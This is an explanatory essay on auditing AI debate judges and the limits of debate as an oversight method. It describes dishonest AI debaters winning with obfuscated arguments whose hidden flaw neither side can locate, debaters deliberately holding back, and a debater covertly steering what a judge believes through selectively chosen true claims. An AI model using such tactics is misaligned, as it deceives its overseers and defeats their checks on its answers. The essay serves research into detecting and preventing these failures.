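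In the second study, researchers asked 954 university graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a poor grade, and compared the answers with university records. The agreement-based model estimated that the first question missed only 2% of the graduates with a poor grade, but the records showed that it missed 26%. A likely reason is that a graduate who forgets or hides a poor grade does so every time the question is asked. The model then treats the three denials as evidence that there was no poor grade.

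### An overall rate or a list of doubtful verdicts?

A developer might use the audit to estimate how often the judge is wrong, or to choose which verdicts a person should review. To make the estimate, the developer needs to know how often the judge is wrong on every kind of question, including the unanimous ones, and the audited questions must be representative of those the judge will face later. For choosing verdicts to review, it's enough that the judge is wrong more often on split questions than on unanimous ones, and that reviewers can settle the split ones.

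In the audit, 420 of the 1,200 verdicts on split questions (35%) are wrong, so it is better to review those questions first whenever s is below 35%. But within that range of s, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 10.5% to 35%. The audit can therefore be a good guide to which questions to review first while doing little to pin down the overall error rate.

The benefit of the review also depends on s. Correcting all 300 split questions removes 94% of the wrong verdicts if s is 1%, but only 43% if s is 20%. The floor drops to zero in both cases because no contradictions remain, yet with an s of 20% the judge is still wrong on 140 of the 1,000 questions.

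Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured both uses with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each of 800 finance questions again in different forms, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

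Inconsistency was a good reason to check an answer, because about 10% of the cases were inconsistent and they contained 40% of the mistakes. The other 60% were in consistent answers, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The share of all mistakes that were in consistent answers also varied a lot within this one field. It was 48% on the easier of two sets of analyst-exam questions and 83% on calculations from financial tables, so a developer can't measure it on one kind of question and assume it will be the same on another.

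Results from other tasks differ even more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from several older OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on the answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time, although a few questions may have had faulty labels. In a smaller test with newer models, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

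If we used the finance result for s, the audit's error rate would be about 15%. With Ding's figure for GPT-4.1, it would be 44%. Neither study tested debate judges, so I wouldn't use either number as an estimate for a debate judge. But the small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were often wrong even when their verdicts stayed the same after the order changed, so a large s is quite possible for AI judges too.

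Ding still found agreement useful for deciding where to use computing time. Stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing the number of mistakes. A developer could reduce the number of debates in the same way, by running two on every question and adding more only where the verdicts differ.

Finding mistakes among the unanimous verdicts takes other evidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested a standard measure of how much a model's answers vary between samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at telling right answers from mistakes that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for mistakes that the model repeated every time.

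A second model did better in their experiments. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer. However, the models wrote their own answers, so there were many ways to be wrong, unlike in a debate with two answers.

The judge's confidence may help as well. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models' probes had both accepted, starting with those where one of the probes was least certain. Among the first 10% on the list, 23% were false, compared with about 10% of all the accepted claims. A reviewer who checked that first 10% would find more than twice as many mistakes as one who checked the same number of claims at random. However, the researchers needed labelled claims to train the probes.

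### When a new protocol produces fewer flips

Suppose the developer changes the debate protocol and repeats the audit on the same questions. Now 850 are unanimous, 100 split 3–1 and 50 split 2–2, so the floor falls from 10.5% to 5%. The judge contradicts itself less often, which also makes training rewards more predictable, but it may not be right more often.

Suppose the judge was wrong on 5% of the unanimous questions before the change, or 35 questions, giving a total error rate of 14%. The new protocol has made another 150 questions unanimous. If the judge has settled on the wrong answer for 55 of them, and everything else is unchanged, the total error rate is still 14%. With more than 55 wrong, it has gone up.

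This could happen if the developer only makes the judge less random. A judge that used to pick Bali in 70% of runs might now pick it every time. Its error rate on that question would fall from 30% to zero if Bali is right, but rise from 70% to 100% if Alaska is right.

An improvement can also increase the number of flips. Suppose the judge used to get the same 100 questions wrong in every run because Bob never raised the decisive objection, and under the new protocol Bob raises it half the time and wins when he does. The error rate across all 1,000 questions falls by 5 percentage points. But the floor rises by about 3 points because verdicts that used to be consistently wrong now vary, so a developer who judged the protocol by its floor would reject it.

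Verdicts alone can't even prove that a change made the judge more accurate. Any set of verdicts is compatible with some answer key and with its exact opposite, and a change that raises accuracy under one key lowers it by the same amount under the other. Assuming the judge is right more than half the time rules out many of these opposite keys, but it doesn't rule out the example with the 55 questions.

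There is evidence that gains in consistency do not always bring equal gains in accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more mistakes that they repeated every time. Replacing a judge with a larger model may therefore reduce flips much more than errors. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for the models' benchmark scores.

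*From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Researchers trained a small model on competition mathematics, using its own majority answers in place of the correct ones. Agreement between its samples rose much faster than when they trained it on the correct answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

Spencer saw a similar danger in jury statistics. The 2006 paper recommends that courts measure how often trial judges and juries agree, but warns in a footnote against using the figure to regulate, reward or punish anyone, because that could corrupt it, and gives wartime body counts as an example.

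## When would a debater with a hidden flaw in its argument leave no trace?

In the audit of 1,000 questions, the error rate depended mainly on how many of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Obfuscated arguments could produce wrong unanimous verdicts. While testing debate with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that people can easily construct such arguments.

### Debates about physics problems

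The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly, so the team added a screening test. To pass, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which made it unlikely that they could solve the harder debate problems themselves.

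The team changed the rules several times because a dishonest debater could use many simple tricks, such as dodging questions, using a vague word and later choosing its most convenient meaning, or making true claims that together gave a false impression. In the structured version, each debater supports its answer with a few smaller claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the debate continues with one of the disputed claims. The debaters break that claim down in the same way until they reach one the judge can decide directly. Whoever wins this last round wins the debate.

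An honest debater therefore has to direct the debate towards the mistake, as Bob did in the prime-counting debate when he named the half with the false count. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument in which the honest debater couldn't tell where the mistake was. As far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics problem they were studying.

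In their recipe, a debater with an answer to defend picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. It argues that the smaller claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each of those points in the same way.

A version in formal logic makes it clearer why this works. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

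1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. If A is true, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. Exactly one claim is false either way, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that F is false but can only guess which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again using another uncertain statement. There are four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, but only one is false in each case.

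### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that isn't prime, but nobody knew its factors when they wrote.

The honest debater reports that a standard test identifies the number as composite, meaning it has smaller factors. To show that the test is reliable, the debater gives a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is never wrong about composite numbers.

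The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and then that it has none larger than X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices of X, which would break the code.

The dishonest debater can likewise complain that one of the two steps in the honest proof is wrong but that it can't tell which. If the judge then checks a few small steps of each argument, every step of the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step of the dishonest one.

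Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that it's much easier to check the proof of a primality test than to factor a huge number. If the proof contained a mistake, the opponent should have been able to find it, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a similar way to discredit the dishonest physics arguments.

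### Why honest arguments look the same

An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached its view, but an honest expert's argument often doesn't either, so this mismatch is not a reliable sign of a hidden flaw. A physicist may recognise the right approach after solving hundreds of similar problems, and then have to construct a much longer argument for someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write out an argument that lets a layperson be 90% sure too.

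Length isn't a reliable sign either, because honest arguments can also be long. When the team began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters' largest disagreement about any single claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Small doubts matter in a long argument because if each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is only 37%.

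The evidence that nobody can find the flaws is weaker. Barnes and Christiano relied on their own team's attempts and hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts. An expert might well find such an argument suspicious, but this helps only if the expert can explain why to the judge.

### Four ways to judge an argument with no located flaw

Barnes and Christiano don't discuss side-swaps or reruns, but we can work out what these would reveal. Suppose debater X defends both answers to each of 100 questions, using a long honest argument for the right answer and an obfuscated one for the wrong answer. Debater Y defends the other answer each time, but can only reply that X has probably made a mistake somewhere. What we can learn from the resulting 200 verdicts depends on how the judge treats an argument in which nobody has found a flaw.

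| What the judge does | Two-sided wins | Flips in a rerun | Wrong verdicts the side-swap proves | Actual wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 100, all by X | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rejects the argument | 100, all by Y | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 100 |
| Follows a cue towards the wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If a judge accepts every long argument, debater X wins on every question, whichever side it argues. A rerun wouldn't reveal this, because X would win again with the same answer, so the developer has to swap the sides to detect it.

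A judge who rejects every argument that might contain a flaw is wrong just as often, because they also reject honest arguments. This is a contradiction only if Y is defending the opposite answer, not just attacking X's argument.

It is natural for a judge to guess when each debater claims that the other has made a mistake but neither can point to it. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. If the judge settles draws by coin toss, a rerun will change the verdict on about half of those questions.

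Real judges will probably do a mixture of these things. Suppose the judge can't tell the two kinds of argument apart and accepts either kind with probability a, independently each time. Half of its verdicts will be wrong whatever the value of a, because it accepts wrong answers exactly as often as right ones. The expected floor from the side-swap is:

floor = (a² + (1 − a)²) / 2

The floor on the error rate is 50% if the judge always accepts or always rejects, 34% if it accepts 80% of the arguments, and 25% if it accepts half of them. A judge who is simply confused by long arguments will therefore produce many contradictions, and the floor will account for at least half the errors on these questions.

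For there to be no contradictions at all, the judge has to treat the two answers differently and favour the wrong one. For example, Alaska might sound like the more sensible choice, so the judge accepts the Alaska argument without proof but demands proof of the Bali argument. All 200 verdicts are then wrong, but the developer would see no difference if the same preference happened to favour the right answers and made all 200 right.

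The cue also has to stay with the answer when the debaters swap sides, unlike a rhetorical trick, which moves with the debater who uses it.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues probably overstates how powerful such tricks would be in a live debate. They added a trick to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point it out. The four types of trick had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

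### When the wrong answer wins every time

A hidden flaw can leave no trace when only the wrong answer has an argument that persuades the judge. Suppose both debaters know from experience that Bali is right but can't turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow. Both also know a long, tidy argument for Alaska with a flaw that neither can find. Whoever has to defend Alaska uses this argument and wins, so Alaska still wins when the debaters swap sides.

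A hidden flaw seems most likely to leave no trace in self-play, where both debaters know the same arguments. A different model might be able to explain why Bali is right, or be unable to make the argument for Alaska, so cross-play could produce a contradiction where self-play doesn't.

A second judge might also see through the argument for Alaska, unless it shares the first judge's weakness, as AI judges often do. People share weaknesses too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors even when they use methods designed to help them check stronger AI systems. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that the institute's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both treat systematic human error as a weak point.

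According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Even a large jury wouldn't help if its members shared the same bias. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that judges need to be reliable on the worst-case claims a debater could steer towards, since an average over ordinary claims can hide a weakness. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of claims could still decide most debates wrongly if the dishonest debater knows which claims those are.

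Carro and colleagues' own experiments with AI panels support the warning about shared bias. When most judges on a panel shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the mistake. Overall, majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The debates also made mistaken judges wrong more often. In panels of three identical models, judges told to hold a false general belief were right about the specific claim 10.9% of the time before reading the debate and 3.9% afterwards. Judges told to hold the true belief went from 91.2% to 97.1%. Both groups therefore became more consistent, and a developer who saw only the mistaken group's verdicts would find very few contradictions. But these judges were told to adopt their beliefs, so they may have held them more firmly than a judge that had picked up the same belief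 in training.

Finally, a debater might deliberately argue less well for one of the answers. If X could win with either answer but holds back when defending Bali, Alaska wins both runs, so X no longer wins with both answers. The verdicts then look the same as those of a sound judge who prefers Alaska for good reasons.

Buhl and colleagues make assumptions that would exclude all of these cases. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. They assume that the debaters don't hold back during training, that the debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, and that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will actually have to judge.

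They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back, and they expect this to require new methods for examining the model's internals. They rely on the newer protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. To limit human error, they exclude questions that involve value judgements and keep to technical subjects on which they expect people to be less biased. Side-swaps and reruns can't confirm any of these assumptions, because a system that violated them could produce the same verdicts as one that didn't.

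### Finding one bad step in a thousand

If the judge examines a few steps in each debate, enough reruns should eventually uncover the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and each debate examines five steps chosen at random. The chance of finding the flaw in one debate is 0.5%. With n debates, it is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Debates | Steps checked in total | Chance of finding the flaw |
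|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 500 | 39% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 600 | 3,000 | 95% |

Twenty reruns would be a lot by the standards of the experiments so far, but there would still be a 90.5% chance that all twenty verdicts are wrong. If only one debate exposes the flaw, the verdicts will split 19 to 1 in favour of the false answer, and a developer who takes the majority verdict will accept it.

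To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the developer needs about 600 debates and 3,000 checks. That is three times as many checks as reading the whole argument would take, because random checks often land on steps already checked. If the developer never checked a step twice, 200 debates would cover the whole argument, but only if the debater used the same argument each time. In a new debate, the debater may write a different argument with the flaw somewhere else.

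These figures also assume that the judge recognises the flaw on seeing it and never objects to a sound step. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps and that a single objection loses the debate. A sound argument then loses 4.9% of its debates, and the argument with the flaw loses 5.4%. The developer would see both arguments usually win and occasionally lose, with nothing to show which one has the flaw.

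The search is much easier if the critic can narrow down where the flaw is. If it can narrow the flaw down to 100 of the 1,000 steps, each debate has a 5% chance of finding it, and about 60 debates give a 95% chance. The search is easier still if the conclusion could survive a few mistakes. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong to make the conclusion false, a single debate has a 41% chance of finding a bad step in a false argument, and twenty debates are almost certain to find one.

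Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They had hoped for much more, but the original theory assumed perfect play. With realistic debaters, they think we can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They also believe that many important decisions don't have arguments that are short or robust enough.

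### The same signs from honest debaters

Contradictory verdicts don't show that anyone was dishonest. If both debaters sincerely believe their answers but give long arguments that the judge can't follow, the judge may guess, and the verdict will flip as often as it would with an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts whatever a confident specialist says, even an honest specialist will win on both sides when the developer assigns it each answer in turn.

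Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. Some of the physics problems had more than one reasonable reading, and even the debaters weren't always sure which answer was correct. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters consult a "question-definer", a person who explained what a problem meant but saw neither the debate nor the answer. After an audit, a developer could have someone clarify the question in a similar way. If the verdicts then stop flipping, ambiguity was probably the cause.

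Ambiguity can be common even in carefully chosen questions. Michael and colleagues picked story questions whose answers several earlier readers had all agreed on. Their debaters still rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of debates and more or less wrong in another 3%. The researchers therefore estimate that even an ideal judge would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Their human judges scored 84% with debate, so nearly half of the apparent mistakes could be due to the questions.

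### What went wrong in the story debates

Michael and colleagues also examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge picked the wrong answer. There were only about 25 of each, and a mistake could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
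| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side appealed to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Question turned on a slight difference in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Exchange was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |

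When Michael and colleagues write that consultants "obfuscated" evidence, they mean that the consultants withheld it. An opponent who has read the story can easily fix this by quoting the missing passage. An obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense is harder to answer because the opponent doesn't know what to quote.

No category in the table describes a flaw that neither debater could find. The closest category, exchanges that were hard to follow, probably accounts for a single debate. This is mildly reassuring, but debaters had little opportunity to build arguments with hidden flaws, because sessions averaged only about 1,000 words and a short quotation from the story could often settle the question. Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on one too soon.

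The causes they did find would probably affect an audit in different ways. A judge who misses an argument or stops too early might not do so next time, so many of these mistakes should show up as flips. A false intuition is more likely to push the judge towards the same answer in every run. If the honest side left out evidence, the judge's answer could flip or stay wrong, depending on whether another debater would think of that evidence.

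Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions, each with a different judge, but they didn't report how often the verdicts disagreed. Someone with access to their data could count the disagreements and see which causes led to the repeated mistakes.

### Misleading the judge with true statements

In the cases so far, the hidden flaw led to a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater that wins with the correct answer and makes only accurate claims, but chooses them so that the judge also learns something else. In the paper's example, the debater shows that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that subtly points to neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked the judge to consider the cause.

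Comparing verdicts would not reveal this. The bridge is unsafe, so the judge is right every time, and an audit would correctly find no errors on that question. But the debater has influenced what the judge thinks about maintenance, which the audit doesn't cover.

Holland and colleagues prove their result for a mathematical form of debate in which one debater works through a long computation, reporting a probability at each step, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report. The debater nudges every report slightly up or down, depending on some hidden fact. If the nudges are small enough, the cross-examiner has no grounds for a challenge and the outcome of the debate hardly changes. But the nudges all point the same way, so the record gradually reveals the hidden fact. The amount of information grows at least in proportion to:

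(size of nudge)² × (number of steps)

until the record has given the fact away.

The proof covers only tiny nudges, up to about 0.04 percentage points when the final result is least sensitive to errors in individual steps. At that size, and ignoring a constant factor, the formula guarantees that much of the hidden fact comes out only after around six million steps. A debater writing in ordinary language has much more freedom, because it can choose which inspection reports to quote. The problem in real debates could therefore be much larger than the theorem suggests, but Holland and colleagues ran no experiments to test this.

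They also measure how much the record reveals about a hidden fact, without testing whether the record gives the judge a false belief. In the bridge example, neglected maintenance may really have caused the damage. To show that a debater can mislead a judge in this way, researchers would have to measure what judges believe after reading the debate.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge the average of many reports as well as individual ones. Averaging cancels most of the random error but preserves nudges that all go in the same direction. An average over 256 steps would catch a nudge at the top of the permitted range, and a debater who kept using it would win at most 1 debate in 150. Catching smaller nudges would require averaging over more steps, which means more work for the judge.

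With ordinary debates, a developer could look for false beliefs that judges pick up from debates they decide correctly. It could ask judges, before and after they read a debate, about related matters that nobody had debated. Carro and colleagues used a similar method to look for beneficial spillover. They had people read a debate about one claim and tested them on another claim about the same general topic. Accuracy on the second claim rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

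## Can a debate be designed so that a hidden flaw shows itself?

Side-swaps and reruns compare verdicts after the debates. A developer can also change the rules of the debate so that a debater with a flawed argument either contradicts itself or isn't rewarded for winning.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano used a rule called cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their words meant partway through a debate. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the model. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards, and quote its answers to the judge.

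Suppose the traveller has $1,000 to spend. Alice claims that the trip to Alaska costs $900, and that a $900 trip is within the budget. In fact the flights alone cost $900 and the hotel costs another $600. If Bob disputes the price, Alice replies, "By the trip I meant the flights." If Bob disputes that the traveller can afford it, Alice replies, "The $900 covers everything." A judge who sees only one of these exchanges won't notice that Alice changes what she means by "the trip".

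With cross-examination, Bob first asks the saved copy, "Does your $900 include the hotel?" If the copy says, "Yes, everything," Bob disputes the price. If it says, "No, just the flights," Bob disputes the budget. The copy can't pick the convenient answer because it isn't told which claim Bob will dispute. Barnes explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a copy that answers at random is also easy to catch, because the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. Similar ambiguity had come up in the team's physics debates, where a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice plus the air bubble inside it.

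Cross-examination is a kind of rerun that tests a debater instead of the judge, and it doesn't need an answer key either. It is more informative than a flipped verdict because we know which debater gave contradictory answers.

However, honest debaters can contradict themselves too. When the team published the idea in 2020, readers discussed a version in which a debater loses if two of its copies disagree. One reader objected that a dishonest opponent could then ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two copies of an honest debater would probably answer differently. Bob might ask whether a trip really begins at the front door or at the airport. If honest copies agree on 95% of such questions, an opponent who asks 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one contradiction. Letting the judge decide whether a contradiction matters avoids this problem, but then the result depends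 on the judge's understanding again.

### Why the copies agree about a hidden flaw

Cross-examination doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can ask any number of copies of Alice whether she stands by both claims, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. They will all say yes, because nothing in the argument is ambiguous. Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so questioning her copies can't reveal it.

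Making Alice commit to one fixed argument helps only if Bob can then find the false part. In theory, cross-examination greatly increases the range of problems that debate can settle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano were already using cross-examination when they reported that obfuscated arguments were still an unsolved problem. On AXRP, Barnes said the team thought it had fixed some problems, including ambiguity, by changing the rules, but that others, including obfuscation, would need a completely different approach.

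*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another way to question a debater, in which the opponent makes up a similar problem with a planted solution and asks the debater to solve it. For example, Bob could multiply two large primes in private, give Alice the result, and ask whether it has a factor below some number. If Alice does no better than guessing, the judge has a reason to distrust her claims about where RSA-2048 has no factors.

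This is attractive because Bob knows the answer to the planted problem even though nobody knows the answer to the original one. But Bob has to make up problems that are similar enough, and according to the same post, the approach fails in some examples. It is hard to see how Bob would plant a solution in a question about which research plan is best.

### Making the prover find the mistake

In the recursive debates so far, Bob had to point to the false part of Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reverses this. Bob, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to find a probability that is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

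1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's first estimate in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains points in proportion to the difference, and Bob loses the same number. If they differ in the other direction, Alice loses points.
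5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two debaters repeat the process with it. In the last round, the score depends on how far Bob's probability is from a human judgement of one small claim.

Every comparison before the last round uses two of Bob's own estimates, so nobody needs to know the correct answers. The available reward grows each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can more than make up for them when Bob's mistake is revealed.

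Suppose Alice, debating Bob, gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Both know that exactly one step is wrong, but neither knows which. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right, but that they can't all be right, so the conclusion is false. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

Alice could still pick a step and say that 99% is too low. If a person then checks that step, Alice gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Not knowing where the flaw is now hurts Alice instead of Bob, who had only a 1% chance of naming the right step under the old rules.

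### Which conclusions survive small doubts?

Bob could abuse these rules when Alice is right. By expressing slight doubt about every subclaim, he might make a true conclusion look unlikely without being far wrong about any one of them. Whether this works depends on how the subclaims combine to support the conclusion.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose we would accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it were correct and supported it. If Alice says 66 are correct and support it, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if she says only 50, one wrong paper is enough.

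The stability condition expresses this difference as a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the mistakes in its subclaims are related:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

For the 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The table compares this case with two fragile arguments. The last column assumes that the conclusion is true but Bob wants to rate it only 10% likely. It shows the smallest false doubt he can express about each subclaim Alice relies on and still reach that rating.

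| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Doubt Bob needs about each subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 23% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 1.8% |
| All 100 steps must be right | 1 | 100 | 0.9% |

With the 66 papers, Bob must be off by at least 23 percentage points on at least one sound paper, so Alice can choose that paper and collect a substantial reward. With the 100 steps, Bob is off by less than one point on each, so Alice would gain almost nothing by challenging any of them.

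Bob's doubts are most damaging when exactly one subclaim is wrong and it could be any of them. An obfuscated argument has the same pattern, so the two are hard to tell apart.

### What the theory guarantees

An honest prover, Alice, is guaranteed an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points if she knows the right answer to every subclaim that comes up and has an argument that is stable at every level. Here d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. The guarantee holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

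Another guarantee protects against a dishonest prover and doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice might use, there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power than Alice, that keeps Alice's average payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly.

Together these results offer a new kind of evidence. Side-swaps and reruns can show that a judge makes at least a certain number of mistakes, but a prover's payoff could show that most of its answers are right. Rearranging the second guarantee, and leaving out some small error terms, gives:

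share of right answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × average payoff

Suppose ρ is 4 and the debaters break each claim down twice. An honest prover should then earn at least 1/64 of a point per debate. If Alice averages 90% of that, the developer can tell without an answer key that at least about 90% of Alice's answers are right.

This works only if Bob is close to the best possible estimator against this prover. A weak estimator would give Alice points for false claims, and the payoff would look like success. The developer could keep Alice fixed and train more estimators to see whether any of them lowers the payoff. If none does, that is encouraging, but the training may have failed to find one that would.

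It might well fail, because the theory shows that a good estimator exists without giving a way to train one. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers. The limit on Bob's computing power also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99, so in practice the result covers only arguments that split each claim into a few parts.

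The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the right side wins on any particular one. It also requires the human judgements in the last round to be right. If every judge wrongly believes that passports take months, Bob will lose points for saying otherwise.

The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem, because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof.

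### Honest arguments that can't win

The protocol does not reward fragile arguments, whether they are true or false. An honest prover whose only argument needs all 100 steps to be right is not guaranteed to win, even if every step is correct and the prover could defend each one.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other researchers, and Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was telling a long, fragile, honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same. It had always been possible to ignore every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also discards honest ones that look obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the physics examples from 2020.

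This seems to me to describe the result accurately, and the researchers who designed the protocol say much the same about its limits. The result is still progress if the alternative is a judge who accepts false arguments, since a developer would usually prefer an unanswered question to a wrong answer. How much is lost depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes thought her debaters might have found more stable arguments for the physics problems if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But an expert whose confidence comes from long experience may not have several independent arguments.

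Fragile arguments are normal in mathematics, because one false step can ruin a proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. That would deal with proofs, but it wouldn't help with a fragile argument about why a particular experiment failed, for example.

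In the same discussion, another commenter proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, which is closer to the judgement needed for research advice.

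### Losing for a fragile argument

Li and colleagues also propose a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds from the same calculation, and Alice has to break that one down next. At the bottom, a person checks a single claim, and Alice loses if it's wrong.

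Bob can pick a subclaim at random, without estimating any probabilities or knowing which subclaims are false. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a false claim, at least 17 of the 66 are bad, so his chance of picking a bad one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρ^d over d levels. The table shows what this means for ρ = 4.

| Times the claim is broken down | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
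|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 25% | 11 |
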